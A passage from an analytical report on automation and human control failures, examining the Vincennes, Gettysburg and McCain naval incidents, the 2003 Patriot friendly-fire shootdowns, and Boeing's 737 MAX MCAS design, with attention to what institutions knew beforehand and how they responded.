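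Fogarty denied that the track numbers had crossed over, but he ruled out only that two aircraft shared the number 4131, and Dotterway's account is about 4474. Fogarty's own timeline gives Dotterway some support. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the ship's data put it at no more than about 385 before the missiles hit. But the computer had probably dropped 4474 before Rogers began to hear about a descent. The mix-up may therefore explain an early false impression, but a confusion of altitude and distance better explains the last reports.

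Stress could have made either mistake more likely, and the displays made both harder to notice, so these explanations only partly conflict. Each could be true even if the computer had the correct altitude.

### Whether this was a failure of control

A defender of the self-interest claim could reasonably argue that the Navy had not lost control of a machine. Aegis met its specification, a person decided to fire, and the missiles hit the aircraft he had targeted. On this view, the case is one of bad judgment in combat, and we can learn little about automation from it.

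But control also includes noticing when something has gone wrong. The crew did not notice, and their captain thought he was facing an F-14. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied air-defense systems whose operators had moved from actively controlling weapons to supervising them. They argue that operators need to understand how the system works and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's output. The man who left the identification setting on Bandar Abbas either didn't understand this weakness in the system or forgot about it under pressure.

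The Vincennes crew trusted each other over a computer that was right, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. More automation might have saved the airliner, at least if the computer had displayed the plane's altitude where Rogers could see it.

The crew also had trouble operating the system. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator, a less experienced officer than the one advising Rogers, pressed "engage" several times without first choosing a weapon. Another operator requested a radar to guide the missiles more than twenty times, but the system rejected the requests because the coordinator had not finished the authorization. These errors briefly delayed the shot and did not cause it, but they suggest that Aegis was hard to use under fire.

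The captain of the *Sides* judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He had an easier job, since he wasn't fighting gunboats and the plane wasn't heading for his ship. Still, his decision shows that a crew could judge the aircraft correctly with the information available that morning.

The shootdown was a failure of control in the sense relevant to this report, though a milder one than being unable to stop a weapon. The Navy's system worked, but the crew could not reliably get the right information from it in combat.

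### What the Navy and its contractor knew

RCA built Aegis, having won the main contract in 1969. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer there in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. He told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss, who had hired him for his combat experience but was not listening to him.

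Jaffe also said that RCA consulted the Navy by sending it a written specification and then holding one meeting of a few hours. This was waterfall development, and a Pentagon software standard limited how much designers and users could revise the specification together.

If Jaffe's memory is accurate, someone at RCA saw the hazard more than ten years before the shootdown. But this is one engineer's recollection after a famous disaster, and Ding doesn't cite a memo from the time. The recollection also doesn't show that the Navy ever heard about the objection. Jaffe's boss may have thought he was turning down a useful feature, without realizing he was accepting a risk to airliners.

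The evidence about testing is less affected by hindsight. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon had tested six weapons systems, including Aegis. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) came out on July 26, just over three weeks after the shootdown, but GAO had finished the fieldwork in March.

In all six cases, GAO found serious problems with how hard the tests stressed the equipment and how realistic the crews' combat tactics were. In five, the tests also put too little stress on the people. A Pentagon directive already required testers to simulate the stress of combat. GAO concluded that the results made weapons look better than they were likely to be in war.

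The problems with the Aegis tests seem especially relevant to what happened in the Gulf. Ding describes land tests at RCA's New Jersey site that could not include firing a missile. At sea, the mock attacks came from a predictable area, and crews could tell when one was about to start because other aircraft left the range. Mock attacks like these give a crew little practice at deciding whether a plane is attacking at all.

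However, GAO was examining a version of Aegis for a new class of destroyer, not the one on the *Vincennes*. GAO did not single out the altitude display, and the Navy could not have read the finished report before July 3. The tests show that the Navy had weak grounds for confidence in how crews would perform, but not that it knew crews would misread an airliner.

The Navy had a strong reason to send an Aegis cruiser anyway. Iran had Silkworm missiles on the coast that could hit a ship within seconds of launch, and Crowe called Aegis the best defense available against them. He acknowledged that the system lost much of its advantage near an airfield, where an aircraft could reach the ship before anyone had time to identify it. Fogarty made a similar point about the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, which it had designed mainly for the open ocean. The Navy was using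 Aegis in conditions it wasn't built for, and it accepted the extra risk to airliners to protect its ships.

### How the government responded

None of the dead belonged to the Navy, and its interest in protecting its own crews added to the danger for outsiders. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate *Stark*, apparently by mistake, and the United States then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Rogers had the *Stark* in mind on July 3. He would be risking his own crew's lives if he wrongly held fire, and strangers' lives if he wrongly fired.

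The first official statements also favored the Navy. President Reagan called the shootdown a "proper defensive action" in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). Crowe told reporters that the plane had been flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims. The inquiry deserves some credit for correcting, within weeks, the public account given by the country's highest-ranking officer.

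Fogarty nevertheless concluded that nobody in the Navy had been negligent, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry did fault one officer for passing on information without checking it. Crist had approved a single administrative censure, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci directed him to withdraw it, according to a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense file. The United States apologized and said it would offer compensation to the victims' families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

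The technical recommendations were more useful and identified the right problems, though only after 290 people had died. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and to make the identification setting follow the aircraft an operator had selected. He also wanted crews to practice among simulated airliners. Crowe added that the screens should show whether a contact was climbing or descending, essentially what Jaffe said he had asked for. Researchers later ran experiments on displays and decisions with the *Vincennes* in mind.

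### The *John S. McCain*

The destroyer *John S. McCain* had touch screens for steering and engine control. On August 21, 2017, near the Strait of Malacca, its crew tried to move control of the engines to a second console and accidentally moved the steering there too. The helmsman thought he had lost steering, and in the confusion the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision.

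The Navy first blamed the crew. Ding cites the Navy's report as an example of calling software flawless because it met its specification. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, seriously faulted the Navy for weak oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and poor procedures. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. A Navy review similarly criticized designers who add automation without considering its effect on people trained on older equipment. In 2019 the Navy said it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

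The Navy had known since 1988 that equipment could work as designed and still mislead a crew in a crisis. Steering controls and combat displays are different products, so it could have fixed the displays and still bought bad steering controls. But the people who died this time were its own sailors, so the Navy had a strong selfish reason to apply the earlier lesson to steering controls as well.

### The *Gettysburg*

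On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two U.S. Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The *Gettysburg* belongs to the same class as the *Vincennes* and also uses Aegis. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like the ones Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing. The two crew members in the first jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it. The second jet sped up, and the missile fired at it passed one or two plane lengths behind.

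TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes from the Navy's investigation, published in December 2025. Several people who stood watch on the ship told investigators that its system for identifying friendly aircraft often failed, sometimes showing old information or failing to match a reply to the right contact. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also worked poorly for weeks and dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. But crew members had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the people on duty that night did not know the identification system was down.

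The *Gettysburg* had also operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis. A helicopter landing forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. An early-warning plane overhead also had radar trouble. The crew ignored or didn't hear some people's calls to cease fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

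The evidence shows much more clearly what people on the ship knew than what Navy headquarters knew. At a briefing, one officer said that the Navy had "discovered" that the identification problem went beyond cruisers and existed "across the board". The same officer called the backlog of software fixes "technical debt", which suggests that some of the flaws were old. Another officer said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies. Neither said when the Navy had first learned about the identification problem.

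The *Gettysburg* is a harder case for the self-interest claim than the *Vincennes*, because it nearly killed four of the Navy's own aviators. The ship went on defending the carrier with identification equipment that its crew had seen fail repeatedly. The Navy had a real reason to keep it there, since the Houthis had been firing missiles and drones at the group that night and the *Gettysburg* commanded its air defense. But the crew could have kept fighting and still told everyone on watch that the identification system wasn't working. That would have taken almost no effort, and the crew's own interest in avoiding friendly fire did not ensure that it happened.

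The Navy did respond seriously. It paid for software fixes and started 15 training initiatives. Investigators judged the captain much more harshly than Fogarty had judged Rogers, calling his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy replaced him a little over a month after the shootdown. But the investigators also named the faulty equipment among the circumstances of the shootdown and concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it, which gives the captain a partial excuse.

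### What military inquiries leave out

The public summary of the *Gettysburg* investigation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the identification system, the data link or Aegis. Someone who read only this summary would probably conclude that the Navy needed better crews and would have no reason to ask about its contractors. The Navy also redacted the names of those responsible and any punishments, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone who bought or maintained the equipment was held accountable.

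Fogarty's report has a similar gap. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in its 153 pages and none to RCA. Fogarty recommended changes to the display but did not investigate who had chosen the original design or whether anyone had objected. He had little time, since he submitted his report 25 days after the shootdown. He also did not focus on the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into the Strait of Hormuz, which Crowe defended in his review.

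Staff from the Aegis program office, who had a stake in the answer, helped analyze the ship's recordings, including how well Aegis had performed. Their finding about the altitude is still trustworthy because sailors on another ship confirmed it. Fogarty's broader verdict that the system's performance was "excellent" deserves more caution, since it depends on counting a hard-to-read display as good performance. The recordings did not cover the consoles that Rogers and his two senior advisers were using, so investigators could not reconstruct what those three had called up on their screens before Rogers turned the key.

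## Army and Pentagon investigations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crews in the 2003 shootdowns acted on incorrect information from their computers, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had misread correct information.

The public record on Patriot is thinner. The Army's board of inquiry remains classified, and so does the full report of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. The public sources are the Board's short summary, a six-page British summary about one of the downed aircraft, and the writings of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's review after the shootdowns. He knows the system extremely well, but he isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army and thinks it ignored him.

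### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where a small crew watches screens. When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. An operator must authorize firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

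Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the semi-automatic mode as a modest step beyond older air defenses and the automatic mode as a large jump. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Safeguard's computer ran most of an engagement once someone had approved its start.

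Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space with everything at stake. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. In automatic mode, its operators also had few chances to influence a decision. Hawley considered the software too brittle for this job, meaning too likely to fail abruptly in situations its designers did not foresee.

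The Army understood at least part of this problem. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the case against using automatic mode on aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode at all. The designers had kept it because it already existed and might be useful in a Cold War emergency. Up to this point, the Army did roughly what the self-interest claim predicts by restricting a feature it had reason to distrust.

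### The 1991 Gulf War

The restriction ended during the Gulf War. Ballistic missiles come in too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in which the system misidentified friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down.

Patriot's best-known failure in the 1991 Gulf War was the timing error that let a Scud through at Dhahran on February 25. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and by then the error was large enough that the system searched for the Scud in the wrong place. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that corrected software had reached Saudi Arabia on February 24, but the Army did not install it in that battery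 until after the attack. One day is not much time to distribute software in a war, so the earlier decision to give the fix low priority probably mattered more.

The software failure at Dhahran gave the Army reason to distrust Patriot, but Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about the system. It had seen Patriot engage Scuds in automatic mode, although scientists soon disputed how many Patriot had hit. The Army came to rely on automatic mode, which it had once told crews to avoid.

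### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A U.S. Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the rear Tornado began to descend, the crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system electronically requested identification and received no reply. The crew fired, and their missile hit the jet at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

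The Royal Air Force inquiry, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found problems on both sides:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. A descending Tornado fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.
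- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had checked the equipment before takeoff, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered a single request during the flight.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code. Nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's computer.
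- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, so they did not have the wider picture of the airspace.
- The planners who set the return route had not taken into account where the Patriot batteries were.

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a 2013 master's thesis at MIT, McCarthy suggests that the criteria were broad because the Army deploys Patriot all over the world. That makes sense for a builder who doesn't know where a battery will be sent, but much less for a deployer who knows that the enemy is Iraq. McCarthy also points out that the crew depended on a single means of identification, which failed.

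The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The British figure seems more reliable, because the inquiry had the jet's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles.

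According to the British account, the crew decided to launch the missile, so the system does not seem to have fired on its own. The crew had little to go on except the software's classification and the lack of a reply from a broken transponder. They had complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defense.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In the next incident, two days later, a Patriot battery locked its radar on an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The battery did not fire at anyone, and nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* quotes a pilot who said that Patriots had regularly been locking on to coalition jets, and who seemed relieved that one fewer radar could now target them.

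After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had units put their launchers on standby. The rest of the system could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before firing.

About a week after the F-16 incident, Patriot displayed a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference involving the radars. Ding describes "ghost tracks" that could appear when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft. The battalion's tactical director, the officer in charge of its fire, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready amounted to ordering it to fire, and the first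 available launcher fired.

A Patriot battery fired a PAC-3, a new missile that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker picked up a Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile hit the plane and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it contributed to the accident, an example of Sagan's point that safety measures can create new ways to fail. The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Either way, the director could not predict how the system would respond to a simple order.

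The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. His objection seems fair, because the director had only a few moments to work out that an order to get ready had launched a missile at a target that wasn't there.

### How often Patriot was wrong

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by U.S. units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, and so reports a friendly-fire rate of 18%. Ding gets 25% (3 of 12) by counting the F-16 incident as another friendly-fire engagement. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so 18% is the better figure.

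Either figure is somewhat misleading because it makes Patriot look wildly inaccurate. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days of war, so two shootdowns is about one per 20,000 sorties. Because there were only two shootdowns, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere between about one in 170,000 and one in 5,700 (the 95% range for a Poisson count of two). The risk was higher for aircraft that flew within range of a battery, and many probably never did.

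A system that errs this rarely can still be wrong in a large share of its engagements if nearly everything in the sky is friendly. In 2003 Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, and there were about 4,500 friendly sorties for each one. If the Army had wanted no more than 1% of engagements to hit friendly aircraft, it could have tolerated an average of 0.09 shootdowns over the whole war, or one per 450,000 sorties. To meet that limit, Patriot would have needed to shoot down friendly aircraft about 22 times less often than it did.

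The two shootdowns would have been a much smaller share of engagements in a heavy attack. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the share would have been 0.2%. Safeguard's logic was meant for roughly this situation. The Board judged that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war the Army fought.

Peacetime flying could not settle whether Patriot was safe. At a rate of one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, an exercise with 1,000 sorties would have no shootdowns about 95% of the time. The Army therefore had to look for smaller errors, such as an aircraft mislabeled on a screen, and its testers did find some.

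### What the Army knew beforehand

The most damaging evidence comes from the Army's operational tests, in which soldiers operate the equipment. According to Hawley's 2007 review, a series of these tests showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Ding, citing Scharre, reports that the testers had specifically identified the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew. The Army had not fully corrected the problem in software upgrades or told operators about it in training. It assumed that operators would catch the errors, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption.

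The military also knew that its encrypted identification system worked badly. The Board wrote that this was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown it, and said it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had found the support for a proper fix. Ding may overstate the role of identification in the friendly-fire incidents by treating it as central. The Tornado's equipment probably lost power, which is a different problem from the system's generally poor performance. The F/A-18 was lost because Patriot fired at a missile that did not exist, and better transponders would probably not have prevented the launch. The system's general weakness still mattered, because it gave the Army a good reason not to treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy.

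Hawley's own warning is harder to assess. In 1992 he was working on a project for the air-defense school at Fort Bliss, Texas, and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode. He says he raised this with the people who developed the system and its training and "got nowhere". He then wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defense, but did not publish it at the time. About 12 years later he gave it to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a technical specialist on the investigating team told Hawley it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

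The endorsement is impressive, but Hawley is our source for it, and an unpublished paper is weak evidence that senior commanders had received a warning. Hawley's 2007 review also complicates his story. He and his colleagues went through about 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no discussion of whether operators could still supervise the system effectively or had enough expertise. Tests had shown problems with human performance, but assessors did not raise an alarm. People often dismissed the problems as training issues that could be fixed later, and most were not fixed.

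Testers knew that the software made mistakes, and at least one psychologist had explained why operators were unlikely to catch them. It is much less clear whether anyone with the authority to keep batteries out of automatic mode had connected these two facts. Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but the Tornado shootdown fits that description poorly because the Army's own tests had revealed the software's mistake.

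### What pushed the Army to go ahead

The strongest reason for using automatic mode, and a good one, was that ballistic missiles left very little time to respond. The coalition also feared that Iraq would use chemical warheads, so it wanted Patriot to hit missiles at high altitude and protect large areas. An operator who insisted on examining every target might have let a missile through. The events of 2003 don't show that the Army was wrong to want a fast missile defense.

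The Army also had bad reasons to trust the system. Hawley describes a culture after 1991 of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British inquiry independently found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot. Hawley also quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which criticized a "fascination with and blind faith in technology."

This confidence made it easier for the Army to shorten operators' training and lower the experience level of its crews after the Gulf War. Patriot's developers had assumed that automation would reduce the need for training. The Army's normal personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but the Army's board thought the training standard was far too low for such a lethal system and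 criticized the training's reliance on rote drills.

The money already spent also put pressure on the Army, at least early on. Hawley told Ding about testing an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Hawley said the Army fielded it anyway because "they had already spent all this money on it". GAO told Congress in 1983 that the Army had gone ahead with production despite major problems in tests. Both examples fit Ding's argument about waterfall development, though neither concerns the software behind the 2003 shootdowns.

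The prospect of friendly fire may also have restrained the Army less because most of the danger from a false alarm fell on other services, while the Army faced much of the danger from holding fire. The three men who died belonged to the Royal Air Force and the U.S. Navy. The Army ran the batteries, and its own soldiers would suffer if a missile got through. The battery that shot down the Tornado was using a rule meant to protect its own crew. The Army surely did not want to kill allied pilots, and no public document suggests that it valued them less. But Patriot is a somewhat less clear case of an organization hurting itself than it first appears.

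### The response

The military's response to the shootdowns supports the self-interest claim better than its earlier conduct does. Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control, and after Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred them from firing without specific permission each time, even in self-defense. This was a serious restriction, because a ballistic missile could easily arrive before permission did. Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight and that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's shots when he wrote in 2017. The military gave up much of its missile defense during a war to stop killing its own pilots, which is real evidence for the weak version of the claim.

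The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and the Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or killed anyone in the coalition. A chemical warhead on a crowded base could have killed many more people than the three who died in the shootdowns, so a commander could reasonably accept some risk of friendly fire for this protection.

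But the Army could have reduced that risk without giving up much protection. It could have loaded the missing identification codes and told crews that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Neither step would have slowed a missile intercept.

The Army also changed the equipment. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a target until an operator explicitly consents. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The Army revised training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the software's classifications.

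Other reforms stalled. In 2005 and 2006 Hawley's team watched soldiers prepare for a test of new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems from the war. The soldiers completed the scheduled training but did not reach the required skill level. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes, and the request for release mostly left out the human problems.

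Hawley attributes this to the limited authority of the Army's evaluators. They could require the program manager to produce a repair plan when a test exposed faulty equipment, but when it exposed poor training, they could tell the commands responsible but not require a response. The Army therefore had no working process for fixing the skills that the hardware depended on. By 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had warned that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests.

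### Whether more operator control would help

For Patriot itself, the Board mainly recommended "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley's team had recommended much the same in 2004. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that he was no longer sure what adequate training for this kind of work would mean.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defense center at Fort Bliss, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very poor at this. They lose track of the situation when nothing happens for a long time, then respond slowly when something does. Operators also need to understand the software deeply to know when it is wrong, and automation gives them less of the practice that builds this understanding. He concludes that it may be unreasonable to expect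 people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

He is also skeptical of rules that require human control. American air defenses had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

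The shootdowns give some support to both views. A consent feature like Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because the tactical director did not intend to fire and the system would have waited for approval. It might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did intend to fire. That crew needed independent information, such as the missing codes or a data link to headquarters, more than another consent step.

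The Board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with Patriot fighting aircraft and missiles at the same time. This is a more serious problem for its remedy, because operators would have even less time to exercise the control it wanted them to have. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to supervise every shot too closely, and he does not oppose highly automated weapons. He wants users to build up trust from experience, crews to train on difficult cases for much longer, and developers to test designs with operators early enough to change them. These recommendations are sensible, but they depend on the training and purchasing reforms that the Army had been slow to make.

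### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

The United States has lost more aircraft to friendly fire in the war with Iran. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had counted three American F-15E jets lost to friendly fire over Kuwait. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributed these March losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. Neither account identifies the weapon. No official finding since 2022 appears to have blamed Patriot for a friendly-fire shootdown, so it would be premature to attribute these losses to it.

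On December 4, 2026, another American aircraft shot down an F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, while the military was still investigating, a Pentagon spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

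## Boeing's internal records on the 737 MAX flight control software

The Army's inquiry into Patriot is still classified, but Congress has published much of what Boeing's engineers wrote to each other about the 737 MAX. After the second crash, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others, and conducted two dozen interviews. The main result was its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Many of the emails in it were written years before the crashes, so hindsight did not shape them.

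Staff for the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, selecting a small number of messages from a very large collection and interpreting them harshly. The report is therefore better evidence that someone at Boeing raised a concern than that the company as a whole understood it. The Indonesian and Ethiopian accident reports provide a partial check, as does the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which regulators from several countries examined how the FAA had approved the plane. The passages the committee quotes from them support its main technical findings.

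### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing needed an airplane to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the 737's main competitor. One industry analyst estimated that a new airplane would cost about $10 billion and that fitting new engines to the existing 737 would cost about $3 billion. Boeing chose to fit new engines, partly because it believed it had no time to develop a new airplane.

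The MAX's new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground. On the previous model, the 737 NG, the engines cleared the runway by only 17 inches. Boeing therefore mounted the MAX's engines farther forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, when its nose points well above the direction of the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. Adding thrust at a high angle tended to push the MAX's nose up further. In one steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, and FAA rules require a smoother response. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

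Boeing then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It lowered the nose automatically by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. If the stabilizer moves far enough, the elevator can't counteract it, and pulling back on the control column no longer raises the nose.

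The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. With a working sensor, the reading falls as the nose comes down, and MCAS stops. A broken sensor could keep giving a high reading even as the nose dropped, so MCAS would push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. The sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and jetways can hit them. A Bloomberg analysis cited by the House committee found at least 140 cases of damage on U.S. planes since the early 1990s.

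Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refueling tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power. Its pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the control column. The MAX's version had none of these protections.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished one that gave false readings. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several cockpit warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

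The next morning, the same plane took off from Jakarta with a different crew, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after the plane left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

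The flight to Jakarta partly supports Boeing's view that pilots could handle a faulty MCAS. But it took a third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, to recognize the problem, and airlines can't count on having a third pilot on board.

### What Boeing's engineers noticed

In 2012 Boeing ran simulator tests in which the stabilizer moved by itself during a steep turn. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cutoff switches and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures likely to destroy the plane and kill several people. On November 1, an engineer asked two test pilots whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make crews react quickly enough. If not, he suggested, perhaps Boeing should raise the danger rating from hazardous to catastrophic.

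The rating mattered because, under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. With the higher rating, Boeing would have struggled to justify a design that depended on one sensor. It kept the lower rating and assumed that pilots would treat a faulty MCAS as a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency, and stop it within about four seconds.

That assumption came from FAA guidance, and the international review found no studies to support it. Boeing's own test was too small to show whether the assumption was right. One of the two pilots was slow, which is consistent with anywhere from about 1% to 99% of all pilots being slow (the 95% confidence interval). Boeing repeated the result in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 instead of testing more pilots. The House committee found no evidence that anyone reported the result to the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule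 required this.

The committee slightly overstates the case when it treats the pilot's slow response as evidence that Boeing knew MCAS could be deadly, since airline pilots rarely fly the steep turn used in the test. But the test was also too easy in one way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had never simulated the many alarms that go off when a sensor fails, and these alarms confused the crews on both flights that crashed.

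Boeing then made MCAS much more powerful. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. When Indonesian investigators later tried the final version in a simulator, two activations that the pilot didn't correct were enough to make the control column too heavy to move.

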